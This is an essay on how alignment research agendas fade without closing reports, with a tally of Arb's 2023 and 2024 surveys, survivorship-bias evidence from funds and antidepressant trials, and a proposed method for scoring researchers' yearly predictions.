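The 2023 survey can serve as a starting list. Its compilers included any agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on. I compared it with the 2024 edition, using four rules, to find out how many agendas lasted a year.

- The starting list contains every entry with a one-sentence summary in the first four parts of the 2023 edition, which cover understanding models, controlling them, using AI to solve the problem, and theory. It leaves out the part on organisations with many lines of work. Two overlapping entries on activation engineering, which means changing a model's internal numbers to steer its behaviour, count as one. This gives 48 agendas.
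- Entries match by description, not by name. An agenda that the compilers merged into a larger one is still live.
- An agenda has dropped out if it has no entry with outputs in 2024.
- A closing report counts if the surveys mention one.

By these rules, 38 of the 48 agendas were still live in 2024 and ten had dropped out. Of those ten, seven had no live entry, one was in the Graveyard, and two remained on the list without outputs.

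| Agenda in 2023 | Status in 2024 | What else the surveys contain |
|---|---|---|
| Editing single facts in a model's weights | No live entry | Work on removing knowledge from models is live in 2025 |
| Imitation learning | No live entry | No separate live entry in 2025 |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | No live entry | A paper on the problem appears under another 2024 entry |
| Concept extrapolation | No live entry | A cross-reference in 2025 to Aligned AI, co-founded by its main researcher |
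| The "sharp left turn" group | No live entry | A post-mortem from 2023 |
| A formal definition of disempowerment | No live entry | No separate live entry in 2025 |
| Performative prediction | No live entry | No separate live entry in 2025 |
| Interactions between language models | Graveyard | The group appears in 2025 under multi-agent theory |
| Reasoning in readable English | No public outputs | Many groups work on monitoring such reasoning in 2025 |
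| Elicit, previously Ought | Entry without outputs | The work had moved to a company by 2023 |

The surveys mention a closing report for only one of the ten. The true number may be higher, because the compilers collected papers and criticisms and did not search for closing statements. This evidence does not show that the other nine were silently abandoned. At least two of them are lookalikes, and judging the rest would require the search described above.

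Some of these agendas may have finished their work. The compilers estimated the number of people working on five of the ten, and none of those five had more than four. Performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they predict, had one researcher and a grant of $33,200. A project of that size can end with a paper, and nobody would expect its author to announce separately that it is over.

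The count has other weaknesses. In 2024 the compilers spent about an hour on each entry and decided what to include by "vibes". They left out Byrnes's work on social instincts until he pointed out the omission in a comment. Without his comment, his agenda would have counted as an eleventh dropout, even though he was about to post his yearly review. The count also gives a one-person project the same weight as training models on human feedback, which around 1,000 people worked on.

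The 2025 edition is even harder to compare with the first, because the compilers reorganised the list around types of solution. They also used language models to help collect and sort the papers. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the listed groups, wrote under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) that the titles given for the group's three outputs appeared to be invented, although the links were correct. The compilers are considering a continuously updated list, which would be more useful to most readers. But anyone following old agendas would need dated copies, because entries could otherwise disappear without a record.

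Some agendas had already ended before the 2023 list was compiled. An appendix to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* contains an earlier Graveyard of 17 entries. For 11 of these, the compilers pointed to ongoing related work, often under another name. For example, they noted that researchers now called debate "Critiques". By 2025 debate was back on the live list under its old name, with six outputs. In the same Graveyard, the compilers put a question mark after ambitious value learning, which Wentworth had described a year earlier as his main long-term target.

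This renaming may partly explain why Gavin remembers the live agendas changing completely in five years. If a fifth of the agendas drop out every year, as in this count, about 15 of the 48 should still be live in 2028, while he expected "a couple".

### Superalignment, Ought and Conjecture

Well-known endings are easier to document than the small ones in the table. Of five possible cases, three remain after excluding the sharp left turn group and Refine, whose authors wrote closing reports. Refine was a programme for new alignment researchers at the company Conjecture. Adam Shimi, who ran it, published what he had learned from it in November 2022.

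In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which would then do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

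People who follow the field disagreed about what had ended. The 2024 compilers put the name "Superalignment" in the Graveyard but kept the agenda on the live list. A reader objected that OpenAI had dissolved the team and that he had seen no new work there towards an automated alignment researcher. One of the compilers replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science team was continuing relevant work and that others were also pursuing the agenda elsewhere. The reader accepted that the wider agenda had survived. A year later the compilers wrote that OpenAI had "no named successor to Superalignment" and no public alignment agenda.

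The team's ending was reported around the world, and Leike, one of its leaders, gave reasons for leaving, so this was not silent abandonment. But he posted about priorities and resources, not about which of the team's technical ideas had worked or whether four years still seemed long enough. OpenAI could have answered both questions in a closing report, even if the work was continuing elsewhere. The original deadline is July 2027, and readers can still ask OpenAI then what became of the goal.

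Ought was a non-profit that studied factored cognition, which means answering a hard question by splitting it into small ones and giving each to someone who sees only that part. If this worked, people might be able to supervise an AI on questions too large for any one of them to judge. Ought tested the idea with human participants and in early 2020 published results on evaluating arguments one step at a time. It later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise papers. In 2023 most of the staff moved to a new company, also called Elicit, with about $9 million in funding. Arb's compilers knew only that "a pivot/spinoff of some sort happened".

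The company still gave a safety reason for its work. It hoped to improve people's reasoning and to pioneer process supervision, which means checking the steps an AI takes as well as its final answer. Process supervision is close to factored cognition, so the company seems to have absorbed the agenda. The change in purpose still matters because Ought's experiments could have shown that factored cognition fails on hard questions, whereas a research assistant can become popular without settling the matter. Ought's 2020 results are a partial record, but a closing report would also have given its staff's final view of the original question and their reasons for ending experiments on people.

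Conjecture began in 2022 and published a retrospective that November, after eight months of work. Its research then included interpretability. In February 2023 it announced a new main proposal, cognitive emulation, which aims to build AI that reasons roughly as people do and so has familiar limits. By late 2024 it called its agenda "cognitive software", in which developers would write and combine programs for particular kinds of thinking. Emulating human reasoning was now the fifth phase of a longer plan, and Conjecture reported that it had already done a fair amount of work on that phase.

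Conjecture announced its new directions, and some of its earlier ideas survived. Lee Sharkey, who had worked on interpretability there, went on to help found Apollo Research. But readers have to look beyond the announcements to learn whether Conjecture found a flaw in its first approach, lost the people who could pursue it, or merely preferred another. The 2025 survey has no live entry for cognitive emulation, which may only mean that Conjecture published nothing the compilers thought relevant that year.

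None of these three cases fits the strict definition of silent abandonment. Well-known organisations cannot easily end an agenda unnoticed, so the clearest examples are probably small projects whose disappearance nobody has investigated.

### Why researchers rarely write them

Writing a closing report takes time, and by then the author has usually started something else. One researcher commented under the 2023 survey that he had written about three assessments of other people's agendas, and that each took around 100 hours just to explain clearly why he disagreed. Authors should need less time for their own agendas, which they know better, but they also have to reconstruct failed attempts and check what they may publish. If a fixed grant funded the work, the money may already have run out.

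Writing a closing report earns little credit. A reader who thanked the compilers of the same survey called overview work "often thankless". Closing reports probably earn even less credit than surveys, which at least help people find promising work. A report on a failed idea mostly helps researchers avoid it, and few of them will notice that help, let alone cite the report.

Authors may also fear for their next grant. The journal editors whom Willroth and Atherton surveyed did not mark researchers down for explaining a change of plan, but a funder choosing between two applicants may be less forgiving. An honest account may also have to mention a manager's decision or a colleague's mistake. Departing employees may have legal reasons for caution. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked leavers to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they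 had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

Many agendas also have no clear end date. Shard theory, which models an agent as a collection of smaller influences on its behaviour, was still on the list of active agendas in 2024, but as "(Descendents of) shard theory". The compilers noted that it had become more of an experimental agenda. Each new project followed from the last, so its researchers could not have announced its end on any particular day. A researcher who has only paused work on an agenda may also put off a closing report for years, because publishing one would mean admitting that they will not return.

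These reasons better explain why long reports are missing than why short ones are. Byrnes explained in only a few sentences why he had given up on a planned post, and Marsh could do the same at the end of her next update.

### Whether much is lost when an idea fades

A researcher might reply that the lack of a closing report matters little, because good ideas come back under new names and published papers remain available after their authors have moved on. If an idea fades because nobody found it useful, writing a closing report would only take time from better work.

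The history of sparse autoencoders supports this view. In December 2022 Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture published an interim report on them. Conjecture moved on, but other groups developed the method in 2023, and by 2025 Arb's compilers listed 44 outputs in the area, more than for any other agenda except attacks that test models for weaknesses. Later researchers could continue the work without a closing report, but only because the interim report gave them published results to build on.

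The reply is weaker when the useful result is a failure. Barnes published her account of the obfuscated arguments problem, and in 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to deal with it. If Barnes and her colleagues had stopped working on debate without publishing the problem, later researchers might have had to rediscover it before they could begin to solve it.

At least one researcher has also partly repeated earlier work. Soares had worked on natural abstractions some years before Wentworth, and a written account of his attempt might have alerted Wentworth sooner to the trouble with infinite systems. It might also have discouraged Wentworth from trying, and then he would not have found natural latents. Repeating old work can be worthwhile, particularly when the second researcher starts from different assumptions.

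These few examples cannot show how often researchers repeat abandoned work. Repetition is hardest to detect when the first group published nothing, because the second group will believe that its work is new. But the examples suggest that how much is lost depends more on whether researchers wrote down what they had tried than on whether they formally ended the agenda.

A useful record should also state the conditions under which the idea failed, because those conditions may change. Ought ran its early experiments with people, before language models could do much of the reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems in steps, the 2024 compilers wondered whether it was "the revenge of factored cognition". By then, a verdict from 2020 that the method "does not work" could have misled researchers. An account of which questions people had failed to split up, and where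 they had gone wrong, would have given researchers something to test on the new model.

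## How missing authors distort the score

When an agenda ends without a report, readers may also misjudge the agendas that continue. If someone estimates how often alignment researchers reach their goals by scoring everyone who posted an update this year, the sample will leave out researchers who gave up and stopped posting, so the field may look more successful than it is. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by only the members who lasted long enough to be recorded. Nobody seems to have measured it for alignment research, but economists have measured it for investment funds.

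### Funds that disappeared

A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it, often in shares. When a fund has done badly for long enough, its managers often merge it into another fund or close it, and a database of current funds then drops the fund's whole history. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided this by taking funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following all of them, including those that later vanished. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return.

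Elton, Gruber and Blake (2001), in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database*, restated the main figures. Of 188 funds, 42 had merged by the end of 1993. They compared funds by alpha, the yearly return above or below what a fund's exposure to the market would predict. The surviving funds averaged −0.13 percent a year and the merged funds −2.88 percent. A simple average suggests that looking only at survivors overstates performance by about 0.6 percentage points a year. Their own estimate from 1996 was higher, at 0.9 points, and they gave a range of 0.4 to 1 point depending on how many years a study covers. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, described their results as ranging from zero to two percent, depending on how they measured performance.

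The average fund's true alpha was only about −0.7 percent, so a bias of one percentage point a year can make a group of losing funds look like winners.

The bias also grows with the length of the record. *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, a 2002 article by Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues on 2,071 funds, put it at 0.07 points a year for one-year samples and about 1 point for samples longer than fifteen years. The article attributed this to funds usually disappearing after several poor years rather than one. Carhart had illustrated the effect with a fund that survives only if its return over every two-year period is high enough. If the fund lasts three years, its middle year counts toward two periods, one with the year before and one with the year after. A bad middle year would have needed unusually good years on both sides, so a surviving fund's middle year was probably good. Longer records contain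 more of these middle years, which increases the bias.

Researchers probably abandon agendas after a run of disappointing years. If so, the longest series of yearly updates tend to come from researchers whose work went well enough to continue. Wentworth's five posts make it unusually easy to check him against his own words, but his results are a poor guide to how the average 2021 agenda turned out.

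Even an early list can have gaps. Elton and colleagues left out funds with less than $15 million because monthly returns for many of them no longer existed. Eighty-three of these 154 small funds vanished, compared with 42 of the 188 larger ones. A commercial database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title listed the small funds but had no monthly returns for 51 of them, nearly all of which had vanished. The economists estimated that this gap alone produced a bias about 40 percent as large as ordinary survivor bias. Arb's list of agendas from 2023 probably has the same weakness, because a project that one person tried for a few months was both unlikely to reach the compilers and likely to end soon.

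### A formula for the apparent success rate

Four quantities are enough to work out the same effect for agendas.

- p is the share of agendas that met their goals.
- a is the chance that an author who met the goal still posts.
- b is the chance that an author who missed the goal still posts.
- r is the share of posted misses that their authors present as successes.

Out of all agendas, a share pa met their goals and still have an author who posts. A share (1 − p)b missed their goals and still have one. Among these posted misses, a fraction r look like successes. Therefore:

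apparent success rate = [pa + (1 − p)br] / [pa + (1 − p)b]

Nobody knows the real values, but as an illustration, suppose there are 100 agendas, with p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. Twenty agendas met their goals, and 18 of their authors still post. Eighty missed, and 24 of their authors still post. A reader therefore sees 42 authors, 18 of them successful, and calculates a success rate of 43 percent. This is more than twice the true rate of 20 percent, even though all 42 authors reported honestly. If a quarter of the 24 posted misses appear as successes (r = 0.25), the reader counts 24 successes among the 42 and gets 57 percent.

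The true success rate is 20 percent in every row of this table.

| a | b | r | Authors still posting | Apparent successes | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 42 | 24 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 56 | 8 | 14% |

Missing authors distort the rate only if success affects who stays. If a and b are both 0.5, half of the authors disappear, but the reader still gets the right rate. The distortion is easiest to see in odds, the number of successes for each miss. When r is zero, the apparent odds are the true odds multiplied by a/b. In the first row, the true odds are 1 to 4 and a is three times b, so the apparent odds are 3 to 4, which is a rate of 43 percent.

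Readers can estimate r from published posts by comparing what authors claim now with what they promised earlier. They can't estimate a or b from the posts, because both depend on people who no longer write them.

The formula also works for a single author's goals. Someone who met 20 percent of their goals, but returns to nine in ten of those they met and three in ten of those they missed, will seem to have met 43 percent. Wentworth's omissions therefore matter, because a reader who scored only the expectations he came back to would have a selected sample. But he did come back to his two biggest failures, so his own b, the share of missed goals he returns to, can't be very low.

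### What a reader can conclude without finding the missing authors

A real reader doesn't know p, a or b. Suppose they know only that an early list had 100 agendas, that 42 of the authors still post, and that 18 of those 42 met their goals. The true success rate could be any whole percentage from 18, if the other 58 all missed their goals, to 76, if they all met them.

The gap between these bounds always equals the share of missing agendas, here 58 percentage points. On Arb's list, where ten of 48 agendas dropped out within a year, it would already be 21 points. The reader can narrow the range by tracing missing authors, but not by scoring the visible ones more carefully. If the reader traces 30 of the 58 and finds that five met their goals, the bounds become 23 and 51 percent.

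Both extremes are unlikely. To narrow the range, a reader might assume that successful authors are at least half as likely to keep posting as unsuccessful ones, and at most three times as likely. Dividing the apparent odds of 3 to 4 by a half and by three gives a true rate between 20 and 60 percent. This range is still wide, and the assumption would need some defence.

The bounds also depend on scoring the visible authors correctly. If r is 0.25 and the reader believes every claim, they count 24 successes and put the true rate between 24 and 82 percent, when it is actually 20 percent. The bounds allow for every possible outcome among the missing authors, but they can still be wrong if the remaining authors have relabelled a few failures as successes.

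### When successful researchers stop posting

In the last row of the table, the bias makes the field look worse than it is. A laboratory or government may hire researchers whose work has gone well and then keep that work private. Salaried researchers also don't need a yearly post to persuade donors, whereas independent researchers without results may have to keep explaining their work to potential funders. If 40 percent of successful authors and 60 percent of unsuccessful ones still post, the reader sees 8 successes among 56 authors, or 14 percent.

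This has happened with hedge funds, private investment funds that can choose whether to report their returns to commercial databases. Barth, Joenvaara and colleagues (2020), in *The Hedge Fund Industry is Bigger*, combined seven of these databases with confidential filings that large funds had to make to a US regulator. Between 2013 and 2016, the funds that reported only to the regulator returned 29 percent in total, weighted by size, compared with 10 percent for the funds in the databases. The funds in the databases still attracted considerably more new money. Barth and colleagues thought this fitted the idea that funds use the databases to raise capital, which large funds may no longer need.

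Earlier studies had found the opposite. A summary by the CFA Institute (2013), a professional body for investment managers, describes one that recovered returns missing from the databases by using the holdings of funds that invest in hedge funds. The missing failures outweighed the missing successes, so the public record looked too good. The two studies covered different sets of funds, which may explain part of the disagreement. But if economists with precise returns can disagree about the direction of the bias, nobody should assume a direction for alignment research, where even success is hard to define.

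A complete list can also be unfair to those who vanished. Another CFA Institute (2013) summary describes "reverse survivorship bias" in mutual funds, which one method put at 0.46 to 0.62 percent a year. A fund may close because of bad luck as well as bad management, and a closed fund has no later years in which to recover, so its record understates how good it was. Similarly, an agenda that ended after two unlucky years may have been more promising than its results suggest, so counting every vanished agenda as a bad idea would overcorrect.

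There may be no systematic evidence on why alignment authors stop posting, but a few have given their reasons. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. Its author had received nine months of funding, and calls funding the main requirement because it "enables everything else". Running out of money could be a result of missing goals, which would lower b, but funders also turn down good projects. *Reflections on AISI* announces a departure from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, for family reasons. Its author planned to start a non-profit for alignment research, so the move doesn't show whether the earlier work had succeeded.

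Urgency may be another reason authors don't post updates. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes how someone who expects AGI within two years might think: "We can't be standing around writing." He was talking about academic papers, which take much longer to write than forum posts. If urgency also stops people from posting updates, it might affect those who met their goals and those who missed them equally, which would leave the success rate undistorted.

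These accounts are too few to support an estimate of a or b. They also have survivorship bias, because they leave out people who stopped posting without explanation. The best-known admissions of failure have the same problem. MIRI reported that its programme had largely failed, and Byrnes reported severe problems with both of his approaches, so b is clearly not zero. But nobody knows how many researchers had an equally bad year and posted nothing.

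### Antidepressant trials, published and unpublished

A reader needs a record of both the missing results and the original goals to separate the effect of missing authors from the effect of redefined goals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a record for drug trials. A company that wants to sell a drug has to register every trial it intends to use in its application, state in advance how it will measure success, and report the results by that method.

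For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of twelve antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a journal article on each trial. If literature searches found nothing, they phoned or emailed the company, and finally sent a certified letter with a deadline for a reply.

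| FDA's verdict | Article presents trial as positive | Article presents trial as not positive | No article found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 5 | 3 | 16 | 24 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen 48 positive trials, or 94 percent. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 percent.

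The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, so p is 38/74. Of those 38, 37 were published, compared with 14 of the other 36, so a is 0.97 and b is 0.39. Eleven of those 14 looked positive when published, so r is 0.79. With these values the formula gives 94 percent. This has to match the observed figure because the formula counts the same trials in a different way, so the match doesn't test whether anyone could have predicted the bias. But a reader can use the formula to remove one cause of the bias at a time.

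Missing trials and recast results both raised the rate considerably, but how much each contributed depends on which is counted first. If the same 51 trials had been published and every article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of them, or 73 percent, would have looked positive. Counted this way, the two causes contribute about equally, with missing trials raising the rate from 51 to 73 percent and recast results raising it from 73 to 94. If all 74 trials had been published and only the 11 had been misleading, the rate would have been 66 percent. In that order, recasting adds 15 points and missing trials add 28.

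The recast articles resemble yearly updates that reinterpret a goal. In all 11 trials, the result on the main measure specified in advance was not statistically significant, and the article presented a different result as if it were the main one. Two articles mentioned the original measure less prominently, and nine left it out. A reader of those nine could not have discovered the change without the FDA's file.

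These trials also show that the bounds can be wrong when failures are relabelled as successes. Someone who knew that 74 trials existed and accepted the results reported in all 51 articles would have put the true success rate between 65 and 96 percent, well above the FDA's figure of 51 percent. With the 51 published trials scored correctly, the bounds would have been 50 and 81 percent.

The published articles also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, which allows comparison between trials that use different scales. The average was 0.41 in the articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the articles made the benefit look about a third larger. All twelve drugs still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined the trials. Similarly, some of the agendas in alignment research could be working even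 if the success rate is inflated.

The researchers ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. They also didn't know why results were missing. Companies may not have submitted them, or journals may have rejected them.

Reporting has since become clearly more open, though some bias remains. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that all 15 positive trials of newer antidepressants and 7 of the 15 negative ones had led to articles that agreed with the FDA. Among the older trials that the FDA had not judged positive, only 3 of 36 had led to such articles.

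### Where the comparison with alignment research fails

Alignment research has no equivalent of the FDA's register. Arb's surveys can show that an agenda existed, but they don't record what its author promised to achieve or by when, and no outside body decides whether the author succeeded. A reader would have to work out from old posts what the goal was and whether it was met, and two careful readers could disagree.

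A trial also ends on a known date, while an agenda may be finished, paused or just slow. The formula doesn't account for unresolved goals such as ARC's forecast for 2022. How such cases are counted can change the result. If Turner and his colleagues had counted the FDA's 12 questionable trials as successes, the true rate would have been 68 percent instead of 51. Unresolved goals are probably much more common in alignment research than among these trials, so how a reader classifies them could matter as much as which authors are missing.

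The incentives also differ, because a company can earn a great deal from a favourable article about its drug, whereas an alignment researcher may gain some respect by admitting that an idea failed. Donations and reputation still give researchers reasons to look successful, but nothing suggests that they present 79 percent of their published misses as successes. The antidepressant figures show that both kinds of distortion can be large, but they can't provide values of b or r for another field.

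Finally, a success rate means something different in medicine than in alignment research. Trials of the same drug test nearly the same question, so a doctor can combine their results, and each missing failure makes the drug look better than it is. Alignment researchers try different approaches to a shared goal, and one that works could be worth more than all the others together. If funders deliberately back unlikely ideas, 19 of 20 may fail without anyone having chosen badly. Someone deciding whether to fund the twentieth would learn more from how the other 19 failed than from an accurate success rate of 5 percent.

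## How to score the record fairly

Without a register like the FDA's, anyone who wants to score yearly updates has to compare old posts with new ones by hand. In 2015 a University of Oxford team made this kind of comparison for medical trials in a project called COMPare. Its method suits forum posts well, and the replies the team received give a scorer some idea of what responses to expect.

### How COMPare found switched outcomes

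Before a medical trial begins, its researchers have to state which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and which one is primary. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines, lets them change the outcomes later if the published article declares and explains each change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether five leading medical journals listed as endorsing CONSORT kept to this rule. It included all 67 trials the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, so the researchers could not pick out the ones that looked suspicious.

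For each trial, a researcher looked for a detailed plan dated before the trial began. If there was none, the researcher used the last version of the trial's public register entry stored before the trial began. The researcher saved every document, listed the planned outcomes and searched the article and its appendices for each one, allowing for different wording. A second researcher checked this work, and a senior member of the team then repeated the whole extraction. If the article declared a change to an outcome, the team counted that outcome as correctly reported and did not judge whether the reason was good.

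The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the trials' 97 planned primary outcomes but only 55 percent of the 818 planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them. Fifty-eight of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy. For each of these, the team sent the journal a standard letter that stated the discrepancies and did not comment on anyone's motives. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, while *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days.

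The team put all its working sheets online, where the people it criticised could check them. It learned of two errors among the 756 discrepancies it had recorded. In both cases, the article had reported the outcome, but in very different terms. That is a low error rate, although it includes only the errors that somebody pointed out.

Editors raised several objections to COMPare. It accepted every declared change, but editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* thought it treated any change as bad science, and wrote that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours for each trial. Two journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to believe because the average article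 included five new outcomes without declaring them.

Twenty research teams replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues sorted these replies by theme. Some researchers stressed how hard trials are to run, while others wrote that they had not meant to manipulate anything or that the changes did not affect the main result. One team regretted the focus on "the negative aspects of published studies". Goldacre's team classed that complaint as a challenge to the discussion's legitimacy, and the other replies as diversion or appeals for trust. Goldacre's team was a party to the dispute, so its labels call for some caution, but none of these replies shows that an article reported what its authors had planned.

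One team made a better objection, that COMPare exaggerated the problem by counting each measurement time as a separate outcome. The team had measured symptoms of depression and anxiety at several times over two years, so this rule produced 21 undeclared outcomes from one trial. COMPare had a good reason for the rule, because researchers who can choose among several dates can pick the one that makes the treatment look best. Still, counting the whole series as one change would have given a much smaller total. Scorers of yearly updates face the same choice when an author promises "a paper with proofs and code", which could be one expectation or three. They should settle the rule before they know which count makes the author look better.

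### A procedure for yearly updates

Most of COMPare's method carries over. A few steps need more care, because forum posts rarely list their goals and researchers often stop posting.

1. Fix the starting list. The scorers choose a date and a rule, such as "every agenda in this survey", and publish the list before looking up any results. It includes authors who never stated anything checkable.
2. Archive the original wording. They save a dated copy of each early post, including its footnotes, and copy every expectation word for word.
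3. Extract the expectations before reading later posts. A scorer who knows that a project failed will notice the sentence that promised it would succeed and may skip a vaguer one beside it. The table of Wentworth's expectations has this weakness. One person can collect all the posts and give the extractors only the early ones. The extractors also write down what would count as meeting each expectation, and whether it is an outcome goal or an activity goal.
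4. Have two people classify each outcome separately. They decide whether the author met the expectation and, if not, which of the five treatments the miss received. They publish how often they agreed before they discuss the differences.
5. Keep "unknown" as a category. It applies when the deadline has passed and nobody can establish what happened. A goal whose deadline is still ahead is "open". The scorecard *Situational Awareness*, which grades an essay of the same name about the future of AI, leaves a forecast of AGI by 2027 open because 18 months remained.
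6. Invite the author's reply. The scorers send the draft entry to the author, allow a few weeks and print any answer. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outsider's record of 53 predictions, asks readers to correct both its interpretation of the predictions and its verdicts.
7. Publish a range. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the industry, has graded 69 of its own forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It gives its success rate as 48 percent if only full hits count, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. With full credit it would be 67 percent.

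The agreement figure in the fourth step can mislead if most expectations get the same verdict. Suppose each scorer marks 80 percent of the expectations as missed and 20 percent as met. If they handed out these verdicts at random, they would still agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

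If the scorers agree on 80 percent of the expectations, and chance alone would produce 68 percent agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 80 percent agreement is much weaker here than it sounds. The scorers would need clearer rules, or would have to admit that the posts are too vague to score.

### Three invented entries

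A starting list might have three researchers. Marsh promised a lie detector, Okoro is training models to stop flattering their users, and Lindgren is trying to prove a conjecture about small neural networks. The scorers saved the researchers' posts from one December and now look at what happened over the following year.

| Original words | First scorer | Second scorer | Author's reply | Published entry |
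|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh: "By the end of June I will release a detector that catches nine out of ten planted lies in a small open model." | Missed, goal reinterpreted | Missed, goal reinterpreted | Links to her own comment from July, which quotes the promise and gives the result of 55 in a hundred | Missed, and reported by the author |
| Okoro: "By December my method will make a model much less likely to flatter its users." | Met | Missed | Says that by "much less" he had always meant a fall of a quarter | Disputed |
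| Lindgren: "I will prove the conjecture by next spring." | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |

Marsh's reply improves her entry. Both scorers had read her December update, where she claimed the aim had been to test planted lies, but they had missed the comment. She still did not meet the goal, but she had told her readers so five months earlier.

Okoro's method cut the share of flattering answers from 40% to 30%. His reply does not settle the dispute, because he explained what he meant by "much less" only after he knew the result. The scorers print the reply so that readers can decide for themselves. A reply can add evidence that already existed, but it should not change what the original wording required.

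Lindgren last posted in March and has not answered two emails. She may be checking a proof she has found, or she may have taken a job elsewhere, so counting her as a failure would be a guess.

The two scorers agreed on two of the three outcomes. One expectation was clearly missed, none was clearly met, and two could be scored either way, so the success rate lies between 0 and 67 percent. As with the bounds for missing authors, the scorers can narrow this range only by resolving unclear entries, for instance by asking Lindgren's co-author.

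Two people separately scoring all 48 agendas from Arb's 2023 survey would need 96 to 672 hours in total at COMPare's pace of one to seven hours per trial. The actual total would probably be near or above the upper end, because the goals are harder to find than in a trial register.

### Authors who grade themselves

Authors can make a scorer's work much easier by leaving their original predictions unchanged and recording outcomes separately. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), his eighth review, he says he has never changed the columns that hold the original predictions and dates. He edits only the column that describes what has happened since, and colours each date to show whether he was accurate,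 too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Brooks wrote many of his predictions in the form "no earlier than", so they count as wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. He predicted that people would not use supplies on Mars before 2032. He now considers that date wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark the prediction as "not wrong" when 2032 arrives.

In mid-2026, Brooks retired his long tables in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) and judged seven predictions before their dates had passed. Six had the form "no earlier than", and he counted all six as right. The seventh predicted frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and he said he had been too optimistic. A scorer should report "no earlier than" and "by" predictions separately, since a combined average would mostly reflect how many of each he made.

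Brooks has also had to decide what his words meant. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028, and by "driverless" he meant that no human would intervene. He has since announced that he will also count services such as Waymo's, whose staff can help a car remotely. The change makes it easier to prove him wrong, but he saw little risk in it because he was already sure that no company would reach 50 cities in time. He uses a category called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived but still depend on hidden human help. The distinction is reasonable, but Brooks alone decides when it applies, and he has a stake in the result.

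He is also tracking five newer predictions, which run to the start of 2036. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will "remain pathetic" compared with human hands. He gives a clear deadline but no test, so two scorers could easily disagree about whether it came true.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about how AI might progress from the systems of that year to superintelligence by the end of 2027, has been graded more elaborately. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. One of the slowest was the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The scenario had it rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

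The overall figure depends heavily on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown as expected. Averaging all 15 gives a pace of 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. They preferred to combine the results by category, which gives 58 to 66 percent, because they consider computing power a less central sign of progress. They published both calculations, so a reader who disagrees can use the other.

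The choice of baseline mattered even more for one measure, the length of programming task that AI can complete reliably. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the forecasting model, but 0.66 times when compared with the originally published graph, which contained an error. Someone who scores the original wording should use the published graph, because that is what readers saw, and mention the corrected one.

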